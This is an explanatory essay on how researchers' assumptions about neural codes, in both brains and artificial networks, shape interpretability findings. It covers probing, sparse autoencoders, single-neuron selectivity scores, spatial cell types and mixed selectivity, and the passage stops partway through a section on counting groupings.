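# How researchers' assumptions about neural codes shape what interpretability finds

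## Coding schemes and where an analyst's expectations enter

A neural code is the relation between activity inside a network and what that activity stands for, such as the colour of an object on a screen, the subject of a sentence, or the position of a piece on a board. Neuroscientists have studied these codes in animals for about a century. More recently, interpretability researchers have begun studying them in artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Unlike neuroscientists, they can record every number in the network, but the recordings alone do not show what the numbers stand for. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that neuroscientists had already found that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to explain a computation, and that AI researchers now have the same trouble finding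 a suitable unit of analysis.

Researchers in both fields have to choose what to look at before they begin. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, add that a wrong assumption about a network's basic parts can make the analysis fail, even with methods that researchers call unsupervised because they need no labels.

### Units, activations and readout

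An artificial network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. One entry in such a list is a unit, and its value for a given input is the unit's activation. In a brain the unit is a neuron and the activation is usually its firing rate. (Usage varies. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call every entry of every list a "neuron", while many people who work on language models keep the word for one kind of entry, described below.)

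When an analyst records n units at once, each input yields n numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in activation space, the space with one axis per unit. If two units respond to a photograph with 3 and 0.5, the photograph's point is (3, 0.5). A direction in this space is a weighted mixture of units, and it may run along one unit's axis or combine many units. An analyst can examine every unit one by one, but there are infinitely many directions, so finding a good one requires fitting extra weights that are not part of the network.

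A linear readout is the simplest way to extract something from the point. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

For a yes-or-no variable, the analyst checks whether y is above zero. This draws a flat boundary through activation space, with the "yes" inputs on one side. Researchers in both fields favour linear readouts partly because a neuron, biological or artificial, also starts by computing something like a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear readout can recover a variable, the next stage of the network probably could too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls this a decent heuristic. That seems about right, because the next stage might not use everything it could extract.

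### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer takes in the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) gives the standard update as

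xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)

where xₗ is the stream at layer l and Fₗ is whatever that layer computes. The stream at any depth is therefore a running sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

Attention layers, which carry information from one token's position to another, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. An MLP layer forms many weighted sums of the stream's entries, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function such as max(0, z), and adds weighted combinations of the results back to the stream. The intermediate values are the MLP neurons. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and one MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

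An analyst studying "units" in a transformer can mean MLP neurons or coordinates of the residual stream. These differ because the non-linear function acts on each MLP neuron individually, whereas one could in principle rotate the stream's axes and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that the coordinates of real models are less arbitrary than this implies.

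Some current models depart from this textbook picture. The models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, keep the transformer but replace the plain residual connection with a more elaborate one. The version that *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines has four parallel streams, mixed through learned weights, so "coordinate 300 of the stream after layer 10" no longer identifies a single number. Its MLP layers are "mixtures of experts", collections of smaller MLPs of which only a few run for any one token, so 13 billion of the model's 284 billion parameters are active at a time.

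### Variable, carrier and form

A coding scheme is a hypothesis with three parts. The variable is the property the network is supposed to track. The carrier is the unit, group of units or direction whose activity changes with the variable. The form is the rule that connects them. Activity might rise in proportion to the variable, each value might have its own unit, or the values might lie around a circle, as days of the week could. "Unit 12 responds in proportion to brightness" specifies all three parts, while "Layer 8 encodes colour" specifies a variable and a rather vague carrier but no form.

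Philosophers have long distinguished between variable and carrier using different terms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the content of a representation from its vehicle and complain that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. Two people can agree that a vision model "has a curve feature" when one means curves in pictures and the other means a direction in activation space.

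The older names for coding schemes mostly describe what carries the information. The survey *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) places sparse coding, in which a tiny fraction of the neurons fire at any time, between local coding (roughly, a dedicated neuron for each item) and dense coding (a large share of the population active for every item). In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) use the term more narrowly. They define a neuron's code as the set of classes that activate it, and the coding scheme as the collection of codes in the population.

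Researchers studying artificial networks disagree about both what carries information and what form it takes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) list three rival hypotheses: information may be encoded in individual neurons, in linear subspaces of activation space (of which single neurons are a special case), or in arbitrary non-linear arrangements. Each hypothesis allows everything the previous one does, and more.

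### Five places where a prior enters

A prior is an assumption about the coding scheme that an analyst makes before analysing the data, either by stating it or by picking a method that has it built in. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where it has a more exact meaning. Priors enter an analysis at five points.

An analyst's expectations enter first through the choice of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated coordinate 221 in the final layer of BERT, a Google language model. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and tended to open with a date, while those from novels fitted neither description. Across four collections of text, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.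 An analyst who used only the Quora questions would have concluded that coordinate 221 responds to questions about the meaning of songs, and would have had no reason to doubt it.

An analyst's expectations also enter through the choice of labels. In supervised probing, the researcher chooses a variable, labels the inputs with it and trains a readout to predict those labels from activations, so the result bears only on that variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions a model trained on games of Othello that at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly. That work labelled the discs "black" and "white". When other researchers relabelled them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, a linear readout was enough.

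Analysts also rarely keep every unit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode the task variables after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. A study that kept only the selective neurons could not have found this. Selection causes a different problem in language models. Researchers often train a readout with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, then report the few remaining neurons as the location of a behaviour. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together, the readout can keep either one and predict almost as well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested neurons said to signal that a model is making things up. The readouts predicted hallucination across models and datasets, but the choice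 of neurons was not unique.

Analysts choose the axes separately from the units. Bolukbasi's team also ranked sentences along random directions, each a random mixture of all the coordinates, and asked two annotators whether the top ten sentences shared a pattern. Both annotators saw one for 20 of 25 single coordinates and 27 of 33 random directions, compared with 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. The top sentences along most axes therefore seem to share a pattern, so finding one along a unit's own axis is weak evidence that the axis is special.

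Lastly, an analyst's expectations enter through the choice of mathematical form, or of the score that counts as success. A common score compares networks by their similarity kernel, which multiplies each unit's responses to two inputs and averages over the units. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky point out that this kernel cannot show whether a code is local or spread across many units. Suppose a layer has 100 units and the inputs fall into two classes. In one network, each class activates its own single unit at strength 1, so two inputs of the same class have a similarity of 1/100 and two of different classes have 0. In another network, each class activates its own half of the units at strength 1, which gives 50/100 and 0. The kernels are identical apart from a constant factor of 50, even though the first code is about as local as a code can be and the second uses every unit in the layer.

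### Stated priors and hidden ones

Some researchers state their priors as explicit hypotheses and try to refute them. In the usual linear picture, a model's vector for a sentence is the sum of vectors for the concepts in it. McCoy and colleagues point out that addition ignores order, so if the concepts are just the words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. They propose instead that networks multiply a vector for each word with a vector for its role (subject, verb, object) and add up the products. To test this, they fit the formula to a network's internal vectors, replace the real vectors with the formula's output, and check whether the network still gives the right answer, which it usually does. They also check the formula on words in positions left out of the fitting. It beats chance there in most cases, but not clearly for a small transformer trained to interleave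 letters, nor for the language model GPT-OSS on arithmetic. They acknowledge that a whole family of related codes would pass the same test.

Other priors sit inside a method where few users would notice them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Training minimises, summed over the tokens t of a text,

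‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)

where xₜ is the activation at token t, D is the dictionary, zₜ lists how strongly each entry is active, and R is a penalty on activity. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, rewrite this in Bayesian terms. Minimising a sum is the same as maximising the exponential of its negative, and that exponential is a product of two parts. One part measures how well the dictionary fits the data. The other, the product over all tokens of exp(−λR(zₜ)), acts as a prior probability for the list of active entries. Because it is a product with one identical factor per token, it treats the concepts at each token as independent of those at every other, and it expects about as many of them at the start of a text as at the end. Nobody has to write that assumption down. It follows from adding up the penalty token by token.

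In the language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation, and activations grew more complex as the text went on. These patterns conflict with the SAE's assumptions, but good data can override a bad prior, so the mismatch does not by itself make the SAE's output wrong. Still, *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) found that SAEs with different built-in assumptions recover different concepts from the same kind of data.

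*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the core assumptions of interpretability as often implicit. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers for a section stating the assumptions their causal conclusions depend on. None had one, though six partly discussed those assumptions. The sample was small, hand-picked and coded by one person. A check of 30 more papers also found no such section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where one could hardly appear.

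An analysis with no prior assumptions faces a mathematical obstacle. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) demonstrates it for methods meant to recover the separate variables behind a dataset without labels. For example, two independent variables z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal distribution, can be mixed into u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent and have the same distributions. For any process that generates images from z₁ and z₂, another process generates the same images with the same probabilities from u and v, so no number of images can show which pair is the real one. The paper's theorem extends this to independent variables in general. The paper does not rule out success in practice, since real data have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised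 Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) recommends that researchers make such assumptions explicit.

Sutter and colleagues show that analysts can't avoid relying on assumptions by allowing every possible form either. They study a test in which an analyst proposes an algorithm, matches its steps to parts of a network, swaps in internal states from other inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching may be. In one experiment, language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 100%. With that much freedom, an analyst learns nothing about the network from a perfect score. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to study as a hypothesis and checking it at neighbouring levels. For instance, after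 finding a selective unit, an analyst can check whether the rest of the population would still function without it.

### Four stimuli and four units

We can work through most of these choices by hand with a very small example. An animal or a network sees one of four stimuli: a red circle, a red square, a green circle or a green square. The variable a represents colour, with +1 for red and −1 for green, and b represents shape, with +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Four possible units have the responses a, b, the sum a + b and the product ab. Each value represents a departure from the unit's average response, since real neurons cannot fire at negative rates.

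| Stimulus | a | b | Unit "a" | Unit "b" | Unit "a + b" | Unit "ab" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Red square | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Green circle | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Green square | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

Each unit's column lists its responses to the four stimuli. Each row gives a stimulus's coordinates in activation space, so in a network with all four units the red square is the point (+1, −1, 0, −1).

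## Single-unit selectivity and the naming of neurons

An experimenter interested only in colour would average the responses of unit "a + b" in the table above over the two shapes. The averages are +1 for red and −1 for green, the same as for unit "a", so the experimenter would label both as colour units. Unit "ab" averages 0 for both colours, so the experimenter would probably call it unresponsive and move on to another unit.

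Selectivity is the degree to which a unit's response changes with a given variable. For decades, neuroscientists measured it one neuron at a time and named neurons after the variables that affected them most. Each name describes a simple coding scheme. "Head-direction cell" specifies a variable (the direction an animal faces) and a carrier (one neuron), and the procedure for assigning the name specifies the form of the code.

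### From tuning curve to label

A neuron outputs a series of brief electrical pulses called spikes. To measure its selectivity for a variable, a researcher divides the variable into bins and calculates the neuron's average number of spikes per second in each, which gives a tuning curve. The researcher then scores how well the curve matches an expected shape, and labels the neuron if the score passes a threshold.

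Vinepinsky, Perchik and Segev (2020), in *A Generalized Linear Model of a Navigation Network*, give the recipes for the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus where many neurons fire according to where an animal is and how it moves. The head-direction score treats each direction θₖ as an arrow whose length is the firing rate rₖ, and measures the length of the average arrow:

R = |Σ rₖ(cos θₖ, sin θₖ)| / Σ rₖ

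Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes per second when a rat faces north and 2 when it faces east, south or west. East and west cancel, north and south leave 8, and the total is 16, so R = 8/16 = 0.5, which is above the cut-off of 0.3. If another cell fires at 10 for both north and south and at 2 for east and west, both pairs cancel and R = 0, although anyone reading its spikes could tell which axis the rat was facing along. The score therefore measures tuning to direction only if the tuning has a single peak.

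The other scores also assume particular firing patterns. The border score is (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the largest share of any one wall that the cell's firing area covers and D reflects how far from the walls the cell fires. A cell with C = 0.9 and D = 0.1 scores 0.8 and passes the cut-off of 0.5. The grid score is high when a cell's firing map has the rotational symmetry expected of a grid. The speed score is a plain correlation between firing rate and running speed, so a cell that fires most at medium speeds can score close to zero.

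To check that a score has not arisen by chance, Vinepinsky and colleagues shift the neuron's firing record in time by a random amount, which breaks its link with the animal's behaviour, and recompute the score. They repeat this 1,000 times and require the real score to exceed 99% of the shuffled ones. This is a sensible guard against noise, but it does not help with cells whose tuning has the wrong shape.

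### The neuron doctrine

The practice goes back to 1959, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats each responded most to edges at a particular orientation, which differed between neurons. Neuroscientists adopted both this finding and the method of varying a simple stimulus, finding what a cell responds to most strongly, and naming the cell accordingly.

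Horace Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) turned the method into a theory, set out as five "dogmas". Barlow held that to understand the nervous system, one should study interactions between cells, because behaviour depends on them. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Inheritance and experience match each neuron's trigger feature, the stimulus that drives it, to patterns that recur in the input. A perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern about as complex as the meaning of a word. A higher firing rate in one of these neurons means greater certainty that its trigger feature is present.

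Barlow's case for naming a neuron after its best stimulus is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If only a few neurons are active at any moment and together must describe the whole scene, each one's activity must be informative by itself. Dedicated cells are most useful for patterns that recur often, such as edges and faces. A neuron can influence other neurons only through its output, so an experimenter who finds its best stimulus has found roughly what its firing signals to them. The label therefore follows from how an economical brain ought to work. Barlow also allowed several cells to represent one percept together, as several words make up a sentence. The theory would be hard to defend if most neurons had no clear trigger feature, or if neurons without one carried as much information as those with one.

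Research on navigation seemed to support Barlow's view. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described neurons in the rat hippocampus that fired when the animal was in a particular spot. According to *Grid codes vs. multi-scale, multi-field place codes for space*, these place cells commonly have one firing area or only a few, which led to the widely accepted idea that they divide a continuous environment into a finite set of places. In 2005 researchers described grid cells, which fire at many spots arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Border cells, speed cells and others followed, and Parra Barrero et al. (2023) call the collection a "zoo" in *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience*.

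The most famous label came the same year, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They found a neuron that responded to varied photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Cells that respond to one person or thing across very different pictures became known as concept cells. They resemble Barlow's word-like neurons, but Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) offer another interpretation in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*. If neurons combine many variables with weights that differ from cell to cell, a few will by chance respond almost exclusively to one thing. On this view, the Aniston neuron is real but lies at the far end of a continuous range of selectivity, so it would be a poor guide to other neurons.

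### Which neurons reach the analysis

Deciding between these readings requires knowing how typical the named cells are, which is hard to find out with traditional methods. *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* (2004), by the vision scientist Bruno Olshausen, lists the ways recordings from V1 favour some cells over others. Olshausen and David Field published the argument as a book chapter and, in 2005, as a journal review.

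The first bias comes from the electrode, which sits outside the cells and most easily detects those with large spikes, so the sample leaves out neurons with small spikes. Olshausen put this loss at 5–10% of the population. Another 5–10% are missed because experimenters look for "visually responsive" neurons and skip those that do not respond to the stimuli used.

Olshausen attributed by far the largest loss, 50–60%, to low firing rates. An experimenter advancing an electrode notices a cell when it fires, so a cell that fires once every few seconds is easy to miss. Olshausen modelled the population with an exponential distribution, in which most cells are quiet and a few are very active. The fraction of cells firing faster than a threshold t is then e^(−t/m), where m is the average rate. If the average is 1 spike per second, a researcher who overlooks every cell firing below 0.9 spikes per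 second loses about 60% of them, and the remaining cells average 1.9, nearly twice the true figure. If the average is 4 spikes per second, the same threshold loses only about 20%. Olshausen plotted both averages, and because the 50–60% figure depends so heavily on which one is assumed, it is the least certain part of his estimate.

The three losses add up to between 60% and 80%. Allowing for some overlap, Olshausen estimated that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of V1, a figure he called generous. In another version of the talk, *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, he combined this estimate with the share of response variance that available models explained in the cells researchers had studied, about 30–40%. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.3–0.4 gives 0.12–0.16, which leaves roughly 85% of V1's function unexplained.

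The 85% is not a measurement, because the multiplication counts every unsampled cell as unexplained, though some of them probably behave like the sampled ones. Some of the unexplained variance may also be noise that no model could predict. The useful part of the exercise is the first factor, the 40% of cells that experimenters sampled. If they chose those cells partly because they responded well to bars and gratings, the success of theories about bars and gratings is less impressive than it looks.

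The choice of stimuli is also a problem. A patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 grey levels has 2³⁸⁴ possible states, more than 10¹⁰⁰, so experimenters can test only a tiny fraction of them. In V1 they mostly chose bars, spots and gratings, the stimuli their theories were about. Olshausen asked whether the standard classes of V1 cells ("simple", "complex" and "hypercomplex") are real or a product of testing neurons with bars of light. He also complained that the pressure to tell a story encourages researchers to show where a theory fits and not where it fails.

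The picture of one place cell for one place depends in part on the size of the enclosure used for recording. Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, recorded from rats in a standard cylinder 76 cm across and in a box of 1.8 by 1.4 metres. In the larger enclosure, the place cells had several firing areas, so the animal could not determine which of those areas it was in from the firing of one cell alone.

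Newer recording methods reduce the sampling problem because researchers no longer have to find cells one by one. The Allen Institute surveyed nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. According to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, fewer than 10% followed the textbook model. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably, but in more specialised ways than the model predicts. The others, about 30% of the total, did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment. Olshausen's figure of 5–10% for unresponsive cells now looks low, although he was thinking mainly of cats and monkeys. Some of the unresponsive mouse neurons might also have responded to other stimuli.

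### Tuning without assumed shapes

Bias can remain even after a neuron is sampled, because the scores may not detect it. In *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) measured how many cells the navigation scores miss. They recorded 794 entorhinal neurons from 14 mice searching for scattered food, and analysed each neuron with both the standard scores and a statistical model that assumes no particular tuning shape.

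The model divides position into 400 bins, head direction into 18, running speed into 10, and the phase of the theta rhythm (a regular oscillation in this part of the brain) into 18. Every bin has its own weight. At any moment the model looks up the four weights for the animal's current state, adds them and takes the exponential:

predicted firing rate = exp(w_position + w_direction + w_speed + w_theta)

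Because each bin's weight can take any value, the curve for direction can have two peaks, and the curve for speed can fall, or rise and then fall. To decide which variables a neuron codes, the team started with the single variable that best predicted its spikes, and added another only if this significantly improved predictions on parts of the recording held back from the fitting. Testing on held-back data matters because a model with 446 weights could fit almost anything in the data used to fit it.

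The standard scores classified 332 of the 794 neurons (42%) as grid, border, head-direction or speed cells. The model identified 561 (71%) as coding position, direction or speed, or 617 if theta is included. Of the 617 neurons, 334 passed none of the standard thresholds. At most 56 of those 334 coded theta alone, so the scores missed at least 278 neurons that coded position, direction or speed, about half of all such neurons. The model missed 49 neurons that the scores had classified, and these tended to have less stable tuning.

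As one would expect from the formulas, the overlooked cells included some direction cells with more than one peak, some speed cells that fired less as the mouse sped up, and many position cells with irregular firing areas that were neither hexagonal nor along a wall. The tuning of cells below threshold was about as stable over a session as that of the labelled cells, so these were not just noisy recordings. *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* likewise starts from the observation that most neurons in this region lack the stereotyped firing patterns of the named types.

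The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Hardcastle's team and Vinepinsky's team both used shuffled data to set theirs, and Hardcastle's team arrived at 0.24 for head direction. A cell with a score of 0.27 is a head-direction cell by Hardcastle's rule but unclassified by Vinepinsky's.

Labelled cells also had more in common with the other cells than their labels implied. In the model, 86% of border cells, 80% of head-direction cells and 83% of speed cells coded at least one other navigational variable. When Hardcastle and colleagues grouped cells by the variables each cell coded and compared the shapes of their tuning curves, only 4 of 32 groups clustered around a common shape. Grid, head-direction and speed cells defined by the scores did cluster, but this was almost inevitable because the scores select cells whose tuning curves have the same shape.

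The set of variables a cell coded could also change with running speed. The team split each recording into slow and fast running, matched the two parts for spike count and for the positions and directions covered, and fitted the model again. Of 234 neurons with consistent results, 177 coded position, direction or both during slow running and 223 did during fast running. Cells without a standard label were the most likely to gain a variable. A tuning curve computed over the whole session averages over this change.

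Hardcastle and colleagues call their approach unbiased, which is fair for the shapes of the tuning curves. But they chose the variables, so a neuron that codes something else is classified as coding nothing. The model also takes the exponential of a sum, which is a product, so it assumes that each variable scales the response to the others by a fixed factor.

A later study involving two of the same researchers, Hardcastle and Lisa Giocomo, showed how much the choice of variables matters. In *Mouse entorhinal cortex encodes a diverse repertoire of self-motion signals* (2021), Mallory, Hardcastle and colleagues attached an accelerometer to the heads of freely moving mice to measure pitch (nose up or down) and roll (tilt to one side) as well as compass direction. Of 179 neurons, 46 (26%) coded pitch and 53 (30%) coded roll. Pitch and roll predicted spikes about as well as running speed, which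 was already an established variable with its own cell type. Only 1% of neurons responded to pitch alone and 5% to roll alone. An earlier study that didn't measure pitch or roll would therefore have described most of these cells by other variables, and its data would not have shown that the descriptions were incomplete.

In a second experiment, Mallory and colleagues tracked the eyes of mice that ran along a virtual track with their heads held still. Of 2,861 neurons, 711 (25%) carried signals about the position or speed of the eyes, and 96% of those also coded the mouse's position or speed on the track. A cell that responded to a landmark could appear to follow the eyes if the mice looked at the landmark, so the team removed the landmarks. The cells' tuning to position on the track changed almost completely (the median correlation between the tracks with and without landmarks was 0.02),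 while their tuning to horizontal eye position largely persisted (0.69).

Vaccari and colleagues conclude more generally that at least some "selective" neurons may be mixed neurons that haven't been tested enough. When researchers claim that a cell responds only to direction, they have ruled out only the other variables in their experiment.

### Spatial cells in networks that do not navigate

The criticism so far has been that labels exclude too many neurons. Luo, Mok and Love (2024) argue in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* that labels also include too many, and that a network not designed for spatial tasks can contain cells that meet the criteria for spatial cells.

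Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory room in which a simulated animal moved around a square area. The animal looked in 24 directions from each of 289 locations, which produced 6,936 pictures. The team fed these to three artificial networks for recognising objects in photographs: the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer. None of the networks received information about movement or the order of the pictures. The team also tested copies of each network with random weights.

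They then studied the networks as a neuroscientist would study a brain. Linear readouts, trained on the pictures from as few as 30% of the locations, recovered the animal's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall at locations outside the training set. In both random and trained networks, the errors were well below those from guessing. Neighbouring locations produce similar views, so any network that turns similar pictures into similar activations will preserve some information about location.

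Luo and colleagues next applied criteria from neuroscience to the individual units, including the usual border score cut-off of 0.5. Many units in both early and late layers qualified as place, head-direction or border cells, and most of these were selective for more than one of the three variables. The number of such units in a layer was not clearly related to how well the team could decode location from that layer.

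Finally, Luo and colleagues tested whether the "spatial" units were needed. They ranked the units by how strongly each met a criterion, removed the top ones, retrained the readout on the rest and measured the error again. The error barely changed even when they removed a large proportion, and removing the same number of units at random gave a similar result. Removing the units with the largest weights in the readout increased the error more, though some decoding was still possible. They conclude that spatial cell types arise in any sufficiently complex network and are superfluous to spatial cognition, and that the search for intuitive cell types "should now be relegated to history".

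The journal eLife called the findings of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* important but the direct evidence for its conclusion incomplete. Three reviewers explained why in their published reports. One pointed out that place and head-direction cells keep working in the dark, when a network that depends on images would have no useful input. The same reviewer suspected that the virtual room's distinctive walls made the task easy, and doubted that rodents see well enough for the comparison to be valid.

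Another reviewer asked about grid cells, which the study does not discuss, and objected that training on spatial error had turned an object recogniser into a navigation system. That objection seems mistaken, because Luo and colleagues kept the networks' weights fixed and trained only the readouts, so the units had their spatial tuning before any readout existed.

The third reviewer gave the most detailed criticism, questioning how well the network's units matched real cells. The reviewer wrote that the firing of real head-direction cells depends very little on the animal's location, and that when experimenters rotate a prominent landmark, the preferred directions of the whole population rotate together, including those that face away from the landmark. The network's head-direction units varied a good deal with location as well as heading, as one would expect of units that respond to something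 visible in the room. Its "border" units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, and only a small minority of its place units were insensitive to heading. The reviewer thought Luo and colleagues had built a useful null hypothesis but had not shown that real neurons do no better than it. The reviewer added that "place cell" describes where a cell fires and need not imply what the cell is for.

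In a provisional reply, the three researchers said that they never meant their networks as a model of the brain. They intended the paper as a warning that, before claiming a special role for a new cell type, researchers should check whether a system with no spatial purpose passes the same test. They defended the linear readout as standard practice in neuroscience, and promised to blur the pictures to match rodent eyesight and to vary the room.

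The warning is convincing, because if a random network contains units that meet the published criteria for a border cell, meeting those criteria is weak evidence that a cell helps an animal navigate. But the experiment doesn't justify the word "superfluous". Removing random units did no harm either, so by the same reasoning nearly every unit in the network is superfluous. The result shows that information about location is spread widely enough that a retrained readout can decode it from the remaining units. An animal that loses its place cells may have no chance to retrain, and decoding a position is much simpler than finding the way home.

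### Specialists that hold up

Experiments that interfere with a cell give better evidence of what it does than correlations do, and the third reviewer criticised Luo and colleagues for leaving them out. In one such experiment, Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) gave sleeping mice a rewarding brain stimulation whenever a particular place cell fired. After waking, the mice headed for the spot where that cell was normally active, so the label "place cell" had predicted where a mouse would go. Luo and colleagues cite lesion studies in which damage to the hippocampal region did not consistently impair navigation. Those lesions removed labelled and unlabelled cells alike, so they bear more on the region's role than on the value of the labels.

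Technology Networks' *Brain's Navigation Cells Switch Maps Depending on Context* describes a 2025 study of grid cells in animals that had to search for something and then return home. The orientation of the grid-cell map drifted slightly during long searches, and the drift predicted the direction in which the animals set off. The researchers did not manipulate the cells, so another signal could have caused both the drift and the change in direction. Still, the correlation is some evidence that the animals use the map, since errors in an unused map would not be expected to affect their path.

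The form of the grid pattern also makes it hard to dismiss as something experimenters wanted to see. Experimenters might look for a cell that marks a place or a wall, but they would be unlikely to look for one that fires on a hexagonal lattice. About twenty years after the discovery, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) call it the most surprising response of a single neuron yet described. Artificial networks offer some support as well. Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023), in *NeuroAI*, discuss work in which grid-like units emerged in networks trained to track their position from their own movements, a task much closer to navigation than object recognition is.

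Hardcastle's data, which undermine the other labels, fit the label "grid cell" better. Among grid cells, 42% also coded direction or speed, compared with 66% of the other position-coding neurons. Most grid cells therefore coded position but not direction or speed, at least while a mouse was looking for food in a familiar box.

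## Mixed selectivity and what a search for specialists leaves out

Most of the other labelled cells in Hardcastle's recordings also coded a second or third variable, so they were not specialists in this sense. Neuroscientists say a unit has mixed selectivity when its response depends on several variables. An experimenter defines those variables, so mixed selectivity differs from polysemanticity, AI researchers' term for neurons that respond to apparently unrelated inputs.

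### Adding and multiplying

In linear mixed selectivity, the effects of the variables add together. In the four-stimulus example, the response of unit "a + b" is 2 higher for red than for green, whether the shape is a circle (+2 against 0) or a square (0 against −2). In nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. The response of unit "ab" is 2 higher for red than for green if the shape is a circle, but 2 lower if it is a square.

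These opposite effects cancel in the averages, so a screen for either colour or shape will discard the unit, even though it responds as strongly and reliably as unit "a". Such screening was common. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* describes averaging over pre-selected neurons as widely used, and notes that it misses most of the structure in single cells.

A statistical test for an interaction between colour and shape would detect unit "ab". But the number of possible interactions grows quickly, from one with two yes-or-no variables to 247 with eight. Testing them all requires many repetitions of every combination of values.

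Whether mixing counts as linear also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a neuron fires 8 spikes per second for a red circle, 4 for a red square, 4 for a green circle and 2 for a green square. Red adds 4 spikes per second for circles but 2 for squares, so the mixing is nonlinear. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the responses become 3, 2, 2 and 1. Red then adds 1 in both cases, so the mixing is linear. In Hardcastle's model, variables combine in this way, adding on a logarithmic scale. For a linear readout, the original scale matters, because a downstream neuron receives spikes rather than the logarithm of the firing rate.

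For a long time many neuroscientists believed that separate groups of cells in the early visual cortex handled colour and shape. If so, cells that are more selective for colour should be less selective for the orientation of edges. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2014) reviews recordings from V1 and the neighbouring area V2 in which researchers found no such relationship. It also describes a model in which a neuron's response is its average response plus the product of a colour pattern and a form pattern. This is close to unit "ab", although the patterns in the model change over time. The paper adds that areas known for one of the two properties also contain weak selectivity for the other, which studies of single neurons tend to overlook even though it can add up across a population.

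### Counting the groupings

Losing unit "ab" deprives the analyst of more than one neuron's worth of data. In a network with only the units "a", "b" and "a + b", the four stimuli are the points (1, 1, 2), (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, −2), which all lie in one plane because the third coordinate is always the sum of the other two.

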